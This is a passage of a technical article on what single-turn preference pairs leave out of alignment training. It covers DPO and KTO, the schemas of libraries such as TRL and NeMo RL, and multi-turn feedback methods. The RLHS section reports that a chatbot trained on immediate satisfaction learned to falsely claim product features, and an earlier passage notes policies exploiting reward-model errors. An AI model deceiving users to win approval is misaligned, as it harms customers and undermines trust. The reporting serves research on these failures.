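# What single-turn preference pairs leave out of alignment training

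## How a preference pair trains a model

A preference pair records one human judgment. It contains a prompt, a response that a rater chose, and one the rater rejected. Developers use large collections of these pairs in alignment training to try to bring a language model's behavior in line with what people want. The format is simple and has worked well, but it leaves out nearly everything else a person could report about the two responses. Whether that matters depends on how training uses the pair.

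In pretraining, a language model learns from an enormous body of writing to predict text by assigning a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). It produces a whole response by repeating this prediction. Post-training turns this predictor into an assistant or agent. It usually starts with instruction tuning, in which the model imitates good answers. Preference training often comes next, followed by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out responses and a reward signal reinforces the better ones. In *Lecture 2* of an open course on post-training, Lambert gives example budgets of about a million prompts for instruction tuning, about a million for preference training, and 10,000 to 100,000 for reinforcement learning.

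Preference training is useful because many requests have no answer key. In *Lecture 8* of the same course, Lambert presents two short poems about an optimistic goldfish and asks which is better. Most people can answer that, including people who could not write a good goldfish poem.

### From the rating screen to a score

In an example from Lambert's second lecture, a rater sees the prompt "Explain why the sky is blue in one sentence" and two responses. Response A attributes the color to Rayleigh scattering, in which molecules in the air scatter the short blue wavelengths of sunlight more than the longer ones. Response B mentions light interacting with the atmosphere "and stuff" and adds that it's basically just physics. The rater clicks A, which adds one entry to the file, with three fields typically named "prompt", "chosen" and "rejected". The entry is the same whether the rater found B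 vague or disliked its tone, and whether the choice was obvious or close.

To use the click, developers train a reward model, which reads a prompt and a response and outputs a single number, the score. The common way to build one is to take a language model and add a small final layer that turns its internal state at the last token into that number. At first the scores mean nothing. What ties them to human choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that the chance of preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

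P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two responses to the same prompt, exp is the exponential function, and σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t)) is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of one half. Chess ratings work on the same principle, with players in place of responses.

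Training then looks for scores that make the recorded choices probable. For one pair, the number it tries to reduce (the loss) is

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

where log is the natural logarithm. Suppose the reward model currently gives the Rayleigh answer a score of 2 and the vague answer a score of 1. The difference is 1, the predicted probability of the rater's choice is about 0.73, and the loss is about 0.31. Had the rater clicked B instead, the loss would be 1.31.

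The slope of the loss determines the size and direction of the update. It equals one minus the predicted probability, here 0.27, and the update raises the chosen score and lowers the rejected score in equal measure. If the two scores were free to move on their own and training took a step of size one, they would go from 2 and 1 to 2.27 and 0.73. The predicted probability would rise to 0.82 and the loss would fall to 0.19. (In a real reward model the update changes the network's weights, so it shifts the scores of many other responses too. That is how a click about the sky can affect an answer about the sea.)

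| Chosen score minus rejected score | Predicted probability of the rater's choice | Loss | Strength of the push |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.27 | 1.31 | 0.73 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

A pair has little effect on the reward model if the model already scores the rater's preferred response much higher than the other, but a large effect if the model scores it lower, whether the model or the rater is mistaken.

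In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model then writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm updates the language model to make high-scoring responses more probable. Early work usually used proximal policy optimization (PPO); a newer algorithm, GRPO, compares several responses to the same prompt. Developers subtract a penalty from the score, equal to β times a measure of how far the model's probabilities have drifted from those of a reference model, usually the model as it stood after instruction tuning. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) explains that without this penalty, training can collapse onto a narrow set of responses that exploit the reward model's errors.

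### Training without a separate reward model

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) introduced DPO, a method that trains the language model directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model. The derivation is short enough to follow in full.

Start with the RLHF objective, score minus penalty. For any scoring function r, the model π that does best on that objective has a known form:

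π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

In this formula x is the prompt, y is a response, and π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives that response. The reference model is π₀, and Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. So the best model is the reference model, tilted toward responses with high scores. Solving for the score gives

r(x, y) = β log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

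Nobody can compute Z(x) in practice, since it is a sum over every possible response. But the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, and Z(x) is identical in both, so it cancels. Putting what remains into the earlier loss gives the DPO loss for one pair:

loss = −log σ( β log[π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x)] − β log[π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x)] )

Here π is the model in training, y⁺ is the chosen response, and y⁻ is the rejected one. Training averages this loss over all pairs. Each of the two terms acts as an implicit score that measures how much more probable a response has become than it was under the reference model.

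At the start of training, π and π₀ are the same model, so both terms are zero and every pair has a loss of 0.69. If β is 0.1, the model could reach a score difference of 1, and so a loss of 0.31, by making the Rayleigh sentence about 148 times more probable than before and the vague one about 148 times less probable. Because the probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, a 148-fold increase across a thirty-token sentence requires an average increase of only about 18% per token.

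The update raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. Its strength depends on how wrongly the model currently ranks the two. Rafailov and colleagues report that a naive version without this weighting can make a model degenerate. The loss does not guarantee that the chosen response becomes more probable, because it depends only on the gap between the two responses. It also decreases when both become less probable, provided the rejected one's probability falls faster.

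DPO outperformed PPO at summarizing Reddit posts. GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred DPO's summaries to human-written reference summaries about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO's. Human raters comparing the two methods directly chose DPO's summaries 58% of the time. The models had at most six billion parameters, which is small by present standards. For the dialogue test, the training data contained 170,000 dialogues, but Rafailov and colleagues evaluated only on the part of the test set with a single exchange between person and assistant.

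### What pairs can express

A large collection of preference pairs can carry quite a lot of information about strength of preference, even though a single pair carries none.

Suppose many raters compare A with B and 73% pick A. Running the Bradley-Terry formula backwards gives a score difference of log(0.73 / 0.27), or about 1. If 73% also prefer B to a third response C, that difference is about 1 as well, so A must lie about 2 above C, and the model predicts that 88% of raters would prefer A to C, though nobody has compared them. With enough comparisons, and a chain of them linking every response to every other, this procedure recovers a score for each response to the prompt. (An extension called the Plackett-Luce model does the same for longer rankings.)

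All of this depends on the Bradley-Terry assumption, which Lambert describes as "a useful approximation, not a law of nature". It also requires more judgments per response pair than most pairs will ever get. When each pair has only one, the reward model has to estimate how often raters would prefer each response by pooling similar cases, and Zhao notes that its inferences are underdetermined outside the range of the data. The model also infers the strength of a preference from how often raters disagree, so if every rater mildly prefers the version without a typo, the inferred difference is enormous.

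Adding the same constant to every score for a prompt leaves the differences between the scores unchanged, so the predicted probabilities stay the same too. Rafailov and colleagues treat scoring functions that differ only in this way as equivalent, and prove that they lead to the same best model under the RLHF objective. The unknown constant is therefore harmless for training, but it matters to anyone who wants to know whether a response is good. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out, a chosen answer is often not correct, only better than the alternative, and both may be wrong.

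### What no number of pairs can express

The model cannot fit some judgments, however many pairs developers collect. The clearest case is a cycle. Suppose three equal groups of raters rank three responses from best to worst, the first as A, B, C; the second as B, C, A; and the third as C, A, B. Each rater is consistent, yet two thirds of raters prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. No scores can reproduce these majorities, because A would have to score above B, B above C, and C above A. The best fit gives all three responses the same score and predicts an even split on every pair, although the actual split is two to one.

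A training file can store such pairs, but a single score per response cannot represent them. Theorists who do without scores can use the von Neumann winner, a policy that wins at least half the time against any other. Rafailov and colleagues mention it in passing. In the example, it would choose each of A, B and C a third of the time.

The cycle also shows the effect of not recording who made each judgment. If the data included each rater's group, three sets of scores would explain all the judgments. The Bradley-Terry formula has no term for the rater, so it cannot distinguish a split between groups from a single population that wavers. The Stanford textbook *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* connects this problem to the independence of irrelevant alternatives, an axiom behind both Bradley-Terry and DPO. The axiom holds that the odds between two options should not depend on which other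 options are available. The textbook traces the axiom's main limitations to differences among people.

Raters often disagree about which response is better. In the human study by Rafailov and colleagues, two raters agreed on only 65% of comparisons between DPO's summaries and PPO's best, and on 87% when the rival summaries were much worse. The Bradley-Terry model predicts more disagreement when two summaries are close in quality. But lasting differences in taste would also produce disagreement, and the pairs alone do not show which is the cause.

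Bradley-Terry also cannot represent incomparable responses. If one response to a grieving user is accurate but brusque and another is kind but vague, a rater might be unable to rank either above the other. The closest the model can come is to give them equal scores, which is a different judgment. A small improvement to one of two equally good responses should make it the better one, but a rater who finds two responses incomparable may well still be unable to rank them after the improvement. Bradley-Terry rules this out because raising one of two equal scores always makes that response the more likely choice.

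A preference pair also doesn't record why the rater chose one answer over the other. Zhao gives the example of two answers to a medical question, one cautious and open about uncertainty, the other shorter but missing a critical caveat. The rater picks the cautious one, but the pair doesn't show how much the caution mattered or how the same rater would judge two longer answers. If raters often reject terse answers because they omit qualifications, a reward model may learn to use length as a predictor of preference, and training will then produce padded answers. More pairs can help if they vary length and caution separately, because length alone will then no longer explain the choices. Even so, they only narrow down which features are associated with preferred answers. Adding written reasons to the dataset would make no difference by itself, because the loss has no term that uses them.

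### Why researchers chose comparisons

Training on human comparisons predates chatbots. *A Survey on Human Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes how researchers in the 2000s had people give numerical rewards directly, which a framework called TAMER learned to predict. Preference-based reinforcement learning then replaced the numbers with comparisons, which are easier for people to provide but harder to learn from because each one contains less information.

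Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind set the pattern for RLHF in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). They asked contractors to compare pairs of video clips, one to two seconds long, of simulated robots and Atari games. Each comparison took three to five seconds. With 700 comparisons per task, the simulated robots performed nearly as well as those trained by ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward. A simulated hopping robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time.

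Christiano and colleagues asked for comparisons mainly because people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. Ratings hold extra information about how good each item is, but they raise calibration problems, as Stanford's *Conclusion* to its textbook notes, because one rater's 4 may be another's 3. To test whether using comparisons reduced performance, Christiano's team also trained a reward model on numerical totals instead. Comparisons did much better on the robot tasks, probably because the size of the rewards varied so widely, and neither method did consistently better on the Atari games. However, the totals came from the simulator, so the experiment did not measure how well human ratings would have worked.

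Besides preferring one clip, the raters in that study could also call the two equally good or say that they could not compare them. Christiano and colleagues stored a tie as an even split. The Bradley-Terry loss needs no change to handle this, and training moves the predicted probability toward one half. They left pairs that raters could not compare out of the database. Six years later, Rafailov and colleagues defined the dataset for DPO so that each example contained only a prompt, a winner and a loser.

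## What the libraries and tuning services accept

Most developers run preference training with code from a library or a commercial tuning service, and they have to put their data into the form it requires. Whether a tie, a comment or a third response influences the model depends on that code, which can lose information in three places.

The schema sets out which fields a training file must contain and what each may hold. If it has no field for ties, whoever prepares the file has to drop them. The loader turns the file into training examples, and it may skip a field or cut a long conversation short. A field that gets through the loader still has no effect if the loss function has no term for it.

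Suppose the rater who preferred the Rayleigh answer had also typed "B is vague". If the schema has no comment field, the remark never reaches the file, and recovering it may mean going back to the rater. If the file includes the remark but the loader skips it, a programmer could probably fix the loader in an afternoon. The remark would still have no effect on the Bradley-Terry loss, and working out how it should affect a score is a research problem.

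(There is a simple test of whether a field matters: scramble its contents, rerun the training with the same random seed, and see whether the loss changes.)

### The dataset types in TRL

TRL is Hugging Face's open-source post-training library. Its *Dataset formats and types* page lists six dataset types, each with its own fields.

| Dataset type | What one example holds | Training methods that take it |
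|---|---|---|
| Language modeling | A whole text or conversation | Supervised fine-tuning (imitation of good answers); PPO, with the text already split into tokens |
| Prompt-completion | A prompt and one response | Supervised fine-tuning; GKD, in which a model learns from a stronger one |
| Prompt-only | A prompt | GRPO, RLOO, Online DPO, Nash-MD and XPO, in which the model writes its own responses during training |
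| Preference | A prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response | DPO and reward models; CPO and ORPO, which resemble DPO but need no reference model |
| Unpaired preference | A prompt, one response and a true-or-false label | KTO and BCO, which also accept preference pairs |
| Stepwise supervision | A prompt, a list of steps and a true-or-false label for each step | Process reward models, which score each step of an answer |

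Each example in Hugging Face's preference dataset type holds exactly two responses, with one field for the chosen response and one for the rejected response. Yet Hugging Face describes preference data as suited to training a model to "choose between two or more possible completions to the same prompt". A developer with a third response must build more pairs from it or leave it out.

The choice of loss is much wider. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* lists 15 loss functions, and the trainer requires a preference dataset for all of them. Some of these losses come from methods that can use more information than a preference pair provides. The full version of EXO uses more than two responses per prompt, but TRL offers a simplified pairwise form. NCA can learn from numerical rewards for several responses, but Hugging Face's *Paper Index* gives the formula for two, the chosen and the rejected. SPPO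 works with the probability that one response beats another, which TRL's version rounds to 1 for the winner and 0 for the loser. Researchers had already worked out how to use this extra information, but the two-field schema can't supply it.

### Labels for one response or one step

Unpaired data is a real exception to the pair. It suits the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in a chat app, where each user sees one response and nobody compares anything. The main method for it is KTO, or Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, named after the psychologists who studied how people weigh gains and losses. Hugging Face's *KTO Trainer* gives the loss for one response, which in the notation used above for DPO comes to

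loss = w · (1 − v), where v = σ(h − k) for a liked response and v = σ(k − h) for a disliked one

Here h is the response's implicit score, as in DPO, and k is β times an estimate of how far the model has drifted from the reference model in general. The weight w lets a developer compensate for having many more likes than dislikes. KTO trains the model to score a liked response above the general baseline k, rather than above a particular rejected response as in DPO. The code estimates that baseline by pairing each prompt with a response to another prompt in the same batch. The KTO paper reports that the method matched or exceeded preference-based methods on models of 1 to 30 billion parameters.

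KTO has also become easier to rely on. In June 2026 Hugging Face listed it as an experimental trainer in *TRL*, but by August it had dropped that label.

KTO also accepts preference pairs, which the trainer automatically splits, labeling chosen responses as desirable and rejected ones as undesirable. These labels add information that no rater gave. If both answers to a medical question are wrong, the less wrong one is still labeled desirable. Hugging Face warns that both responses in a pair can be good or both bad, and advises developers to check the absolute quality of each before splitting, for example with a reward model. But a reward model trained on pairs can't establish absolute quality by itself, because its scores include an unknown constant. Hugging Face's *Reward Modeling* describes an optional loss term that fixes the constant by pulling scores toward an average of zero. A score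 of zero then means roughly "average for this dataset", which may still be poor, so the check needs a reward model trained on absolute ratings.

Stepwise data labels each step of a response. One of Hugging Face's examples asks whether 9.8 or 9.11 is larger. The answer correctly gives the fractional parts as 0.8 and 0.11, then wrongly says 0.11 is larger and concludes that 9.11 is larger. The four steps are labeled true, true, false and false, so a model can learn where the reasoning failed.

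Hugging Face also publishes a table of conversions between dataset types. It lists no conversions into stepwise supervision, but stepwise data can be converted into any of four other types, including unpaired preference data. For that conversion, the suggested code joins the steps and marks the whole answer true only if every step is true, so the 9.11 answer becomes one long response labeled "false". No script can reverse this, because a single "false" doesn't show which step was wrong. The table also has no conversion from unpaired data to preference pairs.

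Hugging Face gives reasoning as the typical use for stepwise labels and lists no conversational version of the format, though such labels might seem suited to giving feedback on each turn of a conversation. Its trainer for process reward models was still experimental in August 2026.

### What happens to an extra column

A TRL dataset can contain columns beyond the required ones, such as a rater's reason or a confidence score. The trainers read a few extra columns, including one that lists the tools available to the model, and the DPO trainer also reads one for images.

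Most other columns are dropped by default. The DPO and reward-model trainers both have a setting called "remove_unused_columns", which is on by default and removes dataset columns the trainer doesn't use. Turning it off is not enough, because the collator, which runs next, decides what goes into each batch of examples. The sample collator for preference data in Hugging Face's *Data collators* builds its batch from the tokens of the chosen and rejected responses. Hugging Face also shows how to carry a numerical score along with other data, which takes about a dozen lines of custom code. For the score to affect training, the loss would also have to use it.

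In an older TRL guide to reward modeling, Hugging Face explained that users could add a "margin" column to record how much better the chosen response was, as Meta had done for its Llama 2 models. The collator passed this number to the loss function, which used it. The current guide doesn't list a margin among the expected fields, so a developer who follows it has no reason to keep one.

According to Hugging Face's *Data Utilities*, the function that splits preference pairs into single responses copies any extra columns onto both new rows. This is harmless for a column that gives the prompt's topic, but a comment such as "clearer than the other one" would be attached to both responses, including the less clear one.

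The loader can also shorten the required fields. By default, the DPO trainer keeps only the first 1,024 tokens of each sequence, very roughly 750 words. Because the responses come at the end, a long enough conversation loses the replies that the rater compared. The reward-model trainer has the same default limit but discards the whole pair if either sequence exceeds it. Users can raise both limits.

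The scripts that people copy to prepare their data discard some information even earlier. Hugging Face gives sample code for a public collection of about 55,000 votes in which people compared two chatbots. The code removes ties, takes the first prompt in each conversation and the first response from each chatbot, and keeps only the chosen and rejected columns. If someone voted after five exchanges, the code drops the last four and applies the vote to the first, which may have had little to do with it. TRL doesn't require this, since its conversational format has room for all five.

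### A ranked list in NeMo RL

NeMo RL, a post-training library from the chipmaker NVIDIA, has the opposite mismatch: its schema can hold more than its training can use.

In NVIDIA's *Direct Preference Optimization in NeMo RL*, each example contains a context, including any earlier turns of the conversation, and a list of completions ranked so that lower is better. The list can hold more than two completions. NVIDIA's *nemo_rl.data.datasets.preference_datasets.preference_dataset*, the reference page for the code that reads these files, includes the note "More completions can be added if needed". A single example could therefore store raters' full ordering of five answers.

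Training can't use a ranking of five answers directly. NVIDIA states that DPO supports only two completions, each a single response, and that the one with the lower rank number is the chosen one. NVIDIA's *Reward Model Training in NeMo RL* describes the same limit and supports only Bradley-Terry reward models. To train on all five answers, a developer would have to split the ranking into as many as ten pairs. The schema also stores each completion as a list of messages, which could hold a longer exchange, but training doesn't support one.

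Here the raters' work can at least sit in the file until the training catches up. If NVIDIA added a loss for whole rankings, perhaps one based on the Plackett-Luce model, nobody would have to change the file format or collect the judgments again. (For people who don't need the list, NVIDIA provides a simpler class with the usual prompt, chosen and rejected fields.)

### OpenRLHF and torchtune

OpenRLHF, another open-source library, focuses more on reinforcement learning. According to its *Supervised & Preference Training (SFT / RM / DPO)*, reward-model training and DPO both read one chosen and one rejected response. The reward-model trainer can also read a margin for each pair, as TRL's once did, if the user switches on a different loss. This is the one case where the schema, the loader and the loss all support the same extra information. The DPO options don't include a margin.

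OpenRLHF's developers have removed KTO training and the ability to build process reward models, so anyone who needs either must install an older release. The library has a multi-turn option that applies the loss to every assistant message, but lists it only for supervised fine-tuning.

torchtune, a library from the PyTorch project, accepts more conversation than any of these examples. PyTorch's *Source code for torchtune.datasets._preference* describes two layouts. One has separate columns for the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response, and supports only single-turn interactions. In the other, "chosen" and "rejected" each contain a full conversation, which starts from the same prompt and may continue for several turns. The sample data is less ambitious. A user asks what to do about a hole in their trousers, and the chosen reply is "Fix the hole." The rejected one is "Take them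 off."

By default, torchtune leaves the user's messages out of the loss, so in the longer layout the log-probability of a conversation is the sum of the log-probabilities of its assistant messages. If two conversations share their first reply and differ only in the second, the first reply adds the same amount to both sums and cancels when DPO subtracts one from the other. The result is the same as comparing only the second replies, with everything before them as context.

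If the conversations diverge earlier, every assistant message from that point on counts toward the loss. There is still only one judgment per pair, and the loss weights every token in the chosen conversation equally. If a rater preferred a conversation for its excellent third reply despite a clumsy second one, training would reinforce each token of the clumsy reply as strongly as each token of the excellent one. torchtune can store a comparison of whole conversations and train on it, but its pair format has no field for marking which turn made the difference.

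TRL can store something similar. If a dataset has no separate prompt column, TRL uses the longest run of opening turns that the chosen and rejected conversations share as the prompt. The remaining messages, however many there are, stay in the chosen and rejected fields.

### Hosted tuning services

Developers using an open-source library can rewrite the data loader or the loss function. Customers of a hosted service can only upload a file and adjust a few settings, such as β, so any information the file's schema leaves out can't influence the training.

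OpenAI's service is the strictest. Each example has an input, a preferred output and a non-preferred output. According to OpenAI's DPO guide, the company trains only on "one-turn conversations", in which both outputs must be the last assistant message. OpenAI is winding down its fine-tuning platform. New users can no longer join, but existing users can create training jobs "for the coming months".

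Microsoft offers DPO for some of the same OpenAI models on its Azure cloud platform, with the same three fields. Microsoft's *Direct preference optimization (preview)* limits users to two completions. Each must include at least one assistant message and may include tool messages, such as search results. A customer could therefore compare two sequences of tool use that lead to an answer. Neither completion can include user messages, so the comparison ends before the user replies.

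Together AI, a company that hosts and tunes open models, lets the input contain a conversation but requires exactly one assistant message in each output. For Amazon's own Nova models, AWS's *Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)* describes a file containing an ordinary conversation whose final assistant message is a list of labeled candidates. AWS requires exactly two candidates, one "preferred" and one "non-preferred", though a list could hold any number, much as in NeMo RL.

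### What "single-turn" means

In the narrower of its two senses, "single-turn" means that the whole conversation is one user message and one reply. torchtune's three-column layout works this way, and OpenAI's wording suggests the same meaning.

In the broader sense of "single-turn," which fits more of these tools, the conversation can be any length but the pair compares only the next reply. In an example from AWS, the user asks for the capital of France, the assistant answers that it is Paris, and the user writes, "Tell me more about it." One candidate reply mentions the Eiffel Tower and the Louvre, while the other only calls Paris a city in France. Neither reply would make sense without the earlier turns, so models trained on such pairs have seen more than isolated questions, and the data can teach them to use context.

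The pair contains no judgment of the rest of the conversation. In the DPO formula, the earlier turns are all part of the prompt, x, and only the final reply is y. If the assistant had named Lyon as the capital in its first reply, no term in the loss would penalize the mistake. The example also ends at the final reply, so it can't show whether the longer answer satisfied the user or led to more questions. From here on, "single-turn" includes any pair that compares only final replies, even if the prompt contains earlier turns.

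| Tool | What one example can store | What preference training uses |
|---|---|---|
| TRL | Two responses or diverging conversations; or one labeled response; or labeled steps | One pair for DPO and reward models; single labels for KTO; step labels for process reward models (experimental) |
| NeMo RL | Earlier turns and a ranked list of responses | Two responses, each a single reply |
| OpenRLHF | A chosen and a rejected response, with an optional margin | The pair; also the margin, for reward models only |
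| torchtune | Two conversations of one or more turns from the same prompt | One judgment, applied to the assistant messages that differ |
| OpenAI (winding down) | An input and two outputs | Two versions of the last assistant message in a one-turn conversation |
| Azure | An input and two outputs, which may include tool messages | The two outputs |
| Together AI | Earlier turns and two outputs | Exactly one assistant message from each output |
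| Amazon Nova | Earlier turns and a list of labeled candidates for the final reply | Exactly two candidates |

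## Feedback on whole conversations

A reply can look good and still send a conversation in the wrong direction, which single-turn pairs rarely record.

### Turning a conversation into a pair

Suppose a user and an assistant have each sent five messages. To make a preference pair, a developer puts everything through the user's fifth message into the prompt. The assistant's fifth reply is one response in the pair, and a different reply to the same message is the other. Training then acts only on the fifth reply.

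The simplest way to apply single-turn methods to dialogue, according to Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2024) in *Regressing the Relative Future*, is to compare replies to one user turn and treat all earlier turns as fixed history. They note that Rafailov and colleagues used this approach for DPO. Developers still use it. *Optimizing Conversational Quality in Spoken Dialogue Systems with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how to train a voice assistant with DPO on such pairs, and the reward model in the *Step-Audio-R1.5 Technical Report* (2026) also compares two replies to the same history.

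A developer could instead cut the conversation after each of the user's messages and get five pairs. Training would then cover the early replies too, but each label would still depend only on how the next reply looks.

The conversion also creates a mismatch between training and use. The first four replies in the file are fixed text, often from another model, but in use the model writes all five. If its second reply contains a mistake, the rest of the conversation may be unlike anything in the file, and the model has not been trained to recover from its own errors. It can therefore do well on the training pairs but badly in conversation. Gao and colleagues call this mismatch covariate shift, the statistical term for a difference between the inputs a model trains on and those it later receives.

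*Beyond Single-Turn* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes static data, where the conversation history is fixed in advance, from interaction, where each reply affects what the user says next. By that definition, a converted pair is static no matter how many turns its prompt contains.

### Answer now or ask first

Someone asks an assistant to plan a day out in Cambridge. The request has two equally likely meanings, because there is a Cambridge in England and another in Massachusetts. If the assistant picks one and writes a plan, it succeeds half the time. If it first asks which city the user means, it succeeds 95% of the time, but the extra exchange costs the user a little patience. Put that cost at 0.1, on a scale where a successful plan is worth 1:

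answer at once: 0.5 × 1 = 0.5

ask first: 0.95 × 1 − 0.1 = 0.85

Over the whole conversation, asking a question first is clearly better than giving an itinerary immediately. But a rater who sees only the first replies has to compare a question with a complete itinerary, and may well prefer the itinerary. Lang, Calandriello and colleagues (2024) argue in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* that raters can hardly judge such a choice without seeing how the user responds and what the chatbot does with the response.

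The assistant should answer a clear request directly if that succeeds 95% of the time, because asking a question would only lower the expected value by 0.1. If p is the chance that a request is ambiguous, answering at once is worth 0.95 − 0.45p and asking is worth 0.85, so the assistant should ask when p is above about 0.22.

Showing raters finished conversations helps less than one might expect. Suppose a rater compares one conversation of each kind. Half the time the direct answer is right, and the rater prefers it because it got there without a question. The other half of the time it is wrong, and the rater prefers the conversation with the question, unless that failed too. Asking therefore wins only 0.5 × 0.95 = 47.5% of comparisons, and a Bradley-Terry model trained on them would score the direct answer slightly higher. The direct answer wins by 0.1 and loses by 0.9, but a preference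 pair records both results in the same way. (If the rater called it a tie whenever both conversations succeeded or both failed, and each tie counted as half a win, asking would win 72.5%.)

One way to avoid this is to continue the conversation several times from each reply and average the results before picking a winner. The comparison is then 0.85 against 0.5, and the label is correct.

### Labels that take later turns into account

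Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, tried this on short factual questions, many of them with several right answers depending on what the user meant. A model wrote six candidate clarifying questions for each factual question. Simulated users, one for each intended answer, replied to every candidate, and the model then gave each user a final answer. In each pair, the chosen candidate was the one that got more users the answer they expected. They trained on these pairs with ordinary DPO. For comparison, they also labeled the same candidates with a reward model trained on 3.8 million single-turn preferences.

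The table shows results on 1,960 test questions. F1 measures how well the model's answers match the ones users expected, and a perfect score is 100.

| Model | Llama 2 (7B) | Llama 3 (8B) | Gemma (7B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers at once | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always asks first, no preference training | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Always asks first, DPO with single-turn labels | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
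| Always asks first, DPO with labels from later turns | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

Both DPO versions used the same file format and loss, so an ordinary preference pair can carry information about later turns, as long as the labeler sees those turns first. But some of the gain may come from better information rather than from looking ahead, because the labels based on later turns relied on the known right answers, which the single-turn reward model didn't have.

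Teaching a model when to ask proved harder. Zhang and colleagues also trained models that could either ask or answer, and broke ties in favor of answering to discourage needless questions. With Llama 2, this model asked about 56% of the time and scored 24.3. Its decisions about when to answer directly were 61.9% accurate, compared with 55.4% for random choices at the same rate.

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, apply the idea to longer tasks. They score a reply by its average result over simulated continuations:

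score(reply) = average of R(conversation so far + reply + simulated continuation)

R = task success − min(λ × tokens, 1) + engagement

Here λ sets the size of the penalty for making the user read and write a lot. One language model judges engagement and another plays the user, in a simulation that runs only a few turns ahead to save computing power. Ranking replies by their scores can then produce ordinary DPO pairs.

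In one example, a simulated user wants a function that splits a text file into words. One reply is a finished program that also lowercases the text and removes common words, which the user hadn't requested. The other asks what the user needs. A judge of immediate helpfulness preferred the program, but the question scored much higher when the score accounted for the next two or three turns.

After DPO with these scores, Llama 3.1 8B wrote programs that passed their tests 13.0% of the time, compared with 11.0% for the same model with a prompt that encouraged questions. Its accuracy on math problems was 16.5%, compared with 12.5%. Wu and colleagues also had 201 people write a document with one of three assistants over at least eight turns. CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6%, and people finished 10.4% sooner than with the original model. But none of the three assistants was trained on immediate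 rewards, so the study can't separate the benefit of looking ahead from the benefit of extra training. Better evidence comes from a document-editing test with simulated users, where looking one to three turns ahead beat three kinds of immediate reward.

CollabLLM also asks for clarification too often. On a separate set of questions, it asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous ones, up from 16% for the original model, but it answered only 72% of the clear ones directly, down from 90%. Using the values from the Cambridge example, this change is a net benefit if more than about one request in eight is ambiguous.

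Some consequences appear only after the conversation ends. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) simulated a shop where a chatbot knows the features of three products and the customer doesn't. The customer has a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. The researchers trained one model on the customer's satisfaction at the end of the chat, and another on the customer's satisfaction after learning whether the purchase met the requirement. They trained both with DPO, using a larger language model as the customer, and then tested them on 200 people.

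| Result | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction right after the chat (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual benefit to the customer (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regret | 64% | 23% |

The worrying result is in the first row, where people who had seen the whole conversation were about equally happy with both chatbots. One chatbot had learned to exaggerate, for instance by claiming 8K resolution for products that lacked it. Judging whole conversations would not have exposed this, because raters needed to know what happened afterwards.

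Hindsight feedback can use simulated purchases instead of real ones. Liang and colleagues simulate the outcome without showing the simulator what the chatbot claimed, so the chatbot can't improve the outcome by exaggerating, even if the simulator makes mistakes. This works well for a shop, where a product either has a feature or lacks it, but it would be much harder for advice about a career or a marriage.

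### Which reply deserves the credit

A label on a whole conversation doesn't identify which replies led to it. As with torchtune's longer pairs, training can therefore reinforce poor replies along with good ones. This problem, called credit assignment, comes from the training objective, so even a perfect set of whole-conversation judgments wouldn't solve it. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, covers 69 papers from January 2024 to July 2026.

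#### Branching from a shared point

Gao and colleagues' method, REFUEL, estimates how a single reply affects a whole conversation. The model talks with a simulated user, then writes a different reply at a randomly chosen turn. The current model continues both versions to the end, and a reward model scores each complete conversation. Since the two are identical up to the chosen turn, the difference between their scores is, on average, the effect of choosing one reply over the other.

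The loss fits the model to that difference:

loss = ( (1/η) · { log[π(y | s) / πₜ(y | s)] − log[π(y′ | s) / πₜ(y′ | s)] } − [r(c) − r(c′)] )²

Here s is the shared part of the conversation, y and y′ are the two replies, and c and c′ are the complete conversations that follow. The model in training is π, the version that generated the conversations is πₜ, and η sets the size of the update. In the Cambridge example, score differences vary widely but average 0.35 in favor of asking. A squared loss is smallest at the average, so with η = 1, the training target multiplies the odds of asking over answering by e^0.35, or about 1.42. A majority of pairwise wins gets this case wrong, but REFUEL gets it right because it keeps the size of each difference. It still needs a reward model whose scores reflect those sizes.

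REFUEL also deals with covariate shift, because the model trains on conversations it produced itself. Gao and colleagues compared it with several versions of REBEL, an earlier single-turn method with the same kind of loss. All started from Llama 3 8B, and a 70-billion-parameter model simulated the user. GPT-4 then compared their responses with the original model's over five turns.

| Training | Average win rate against the original model |
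|---|---|
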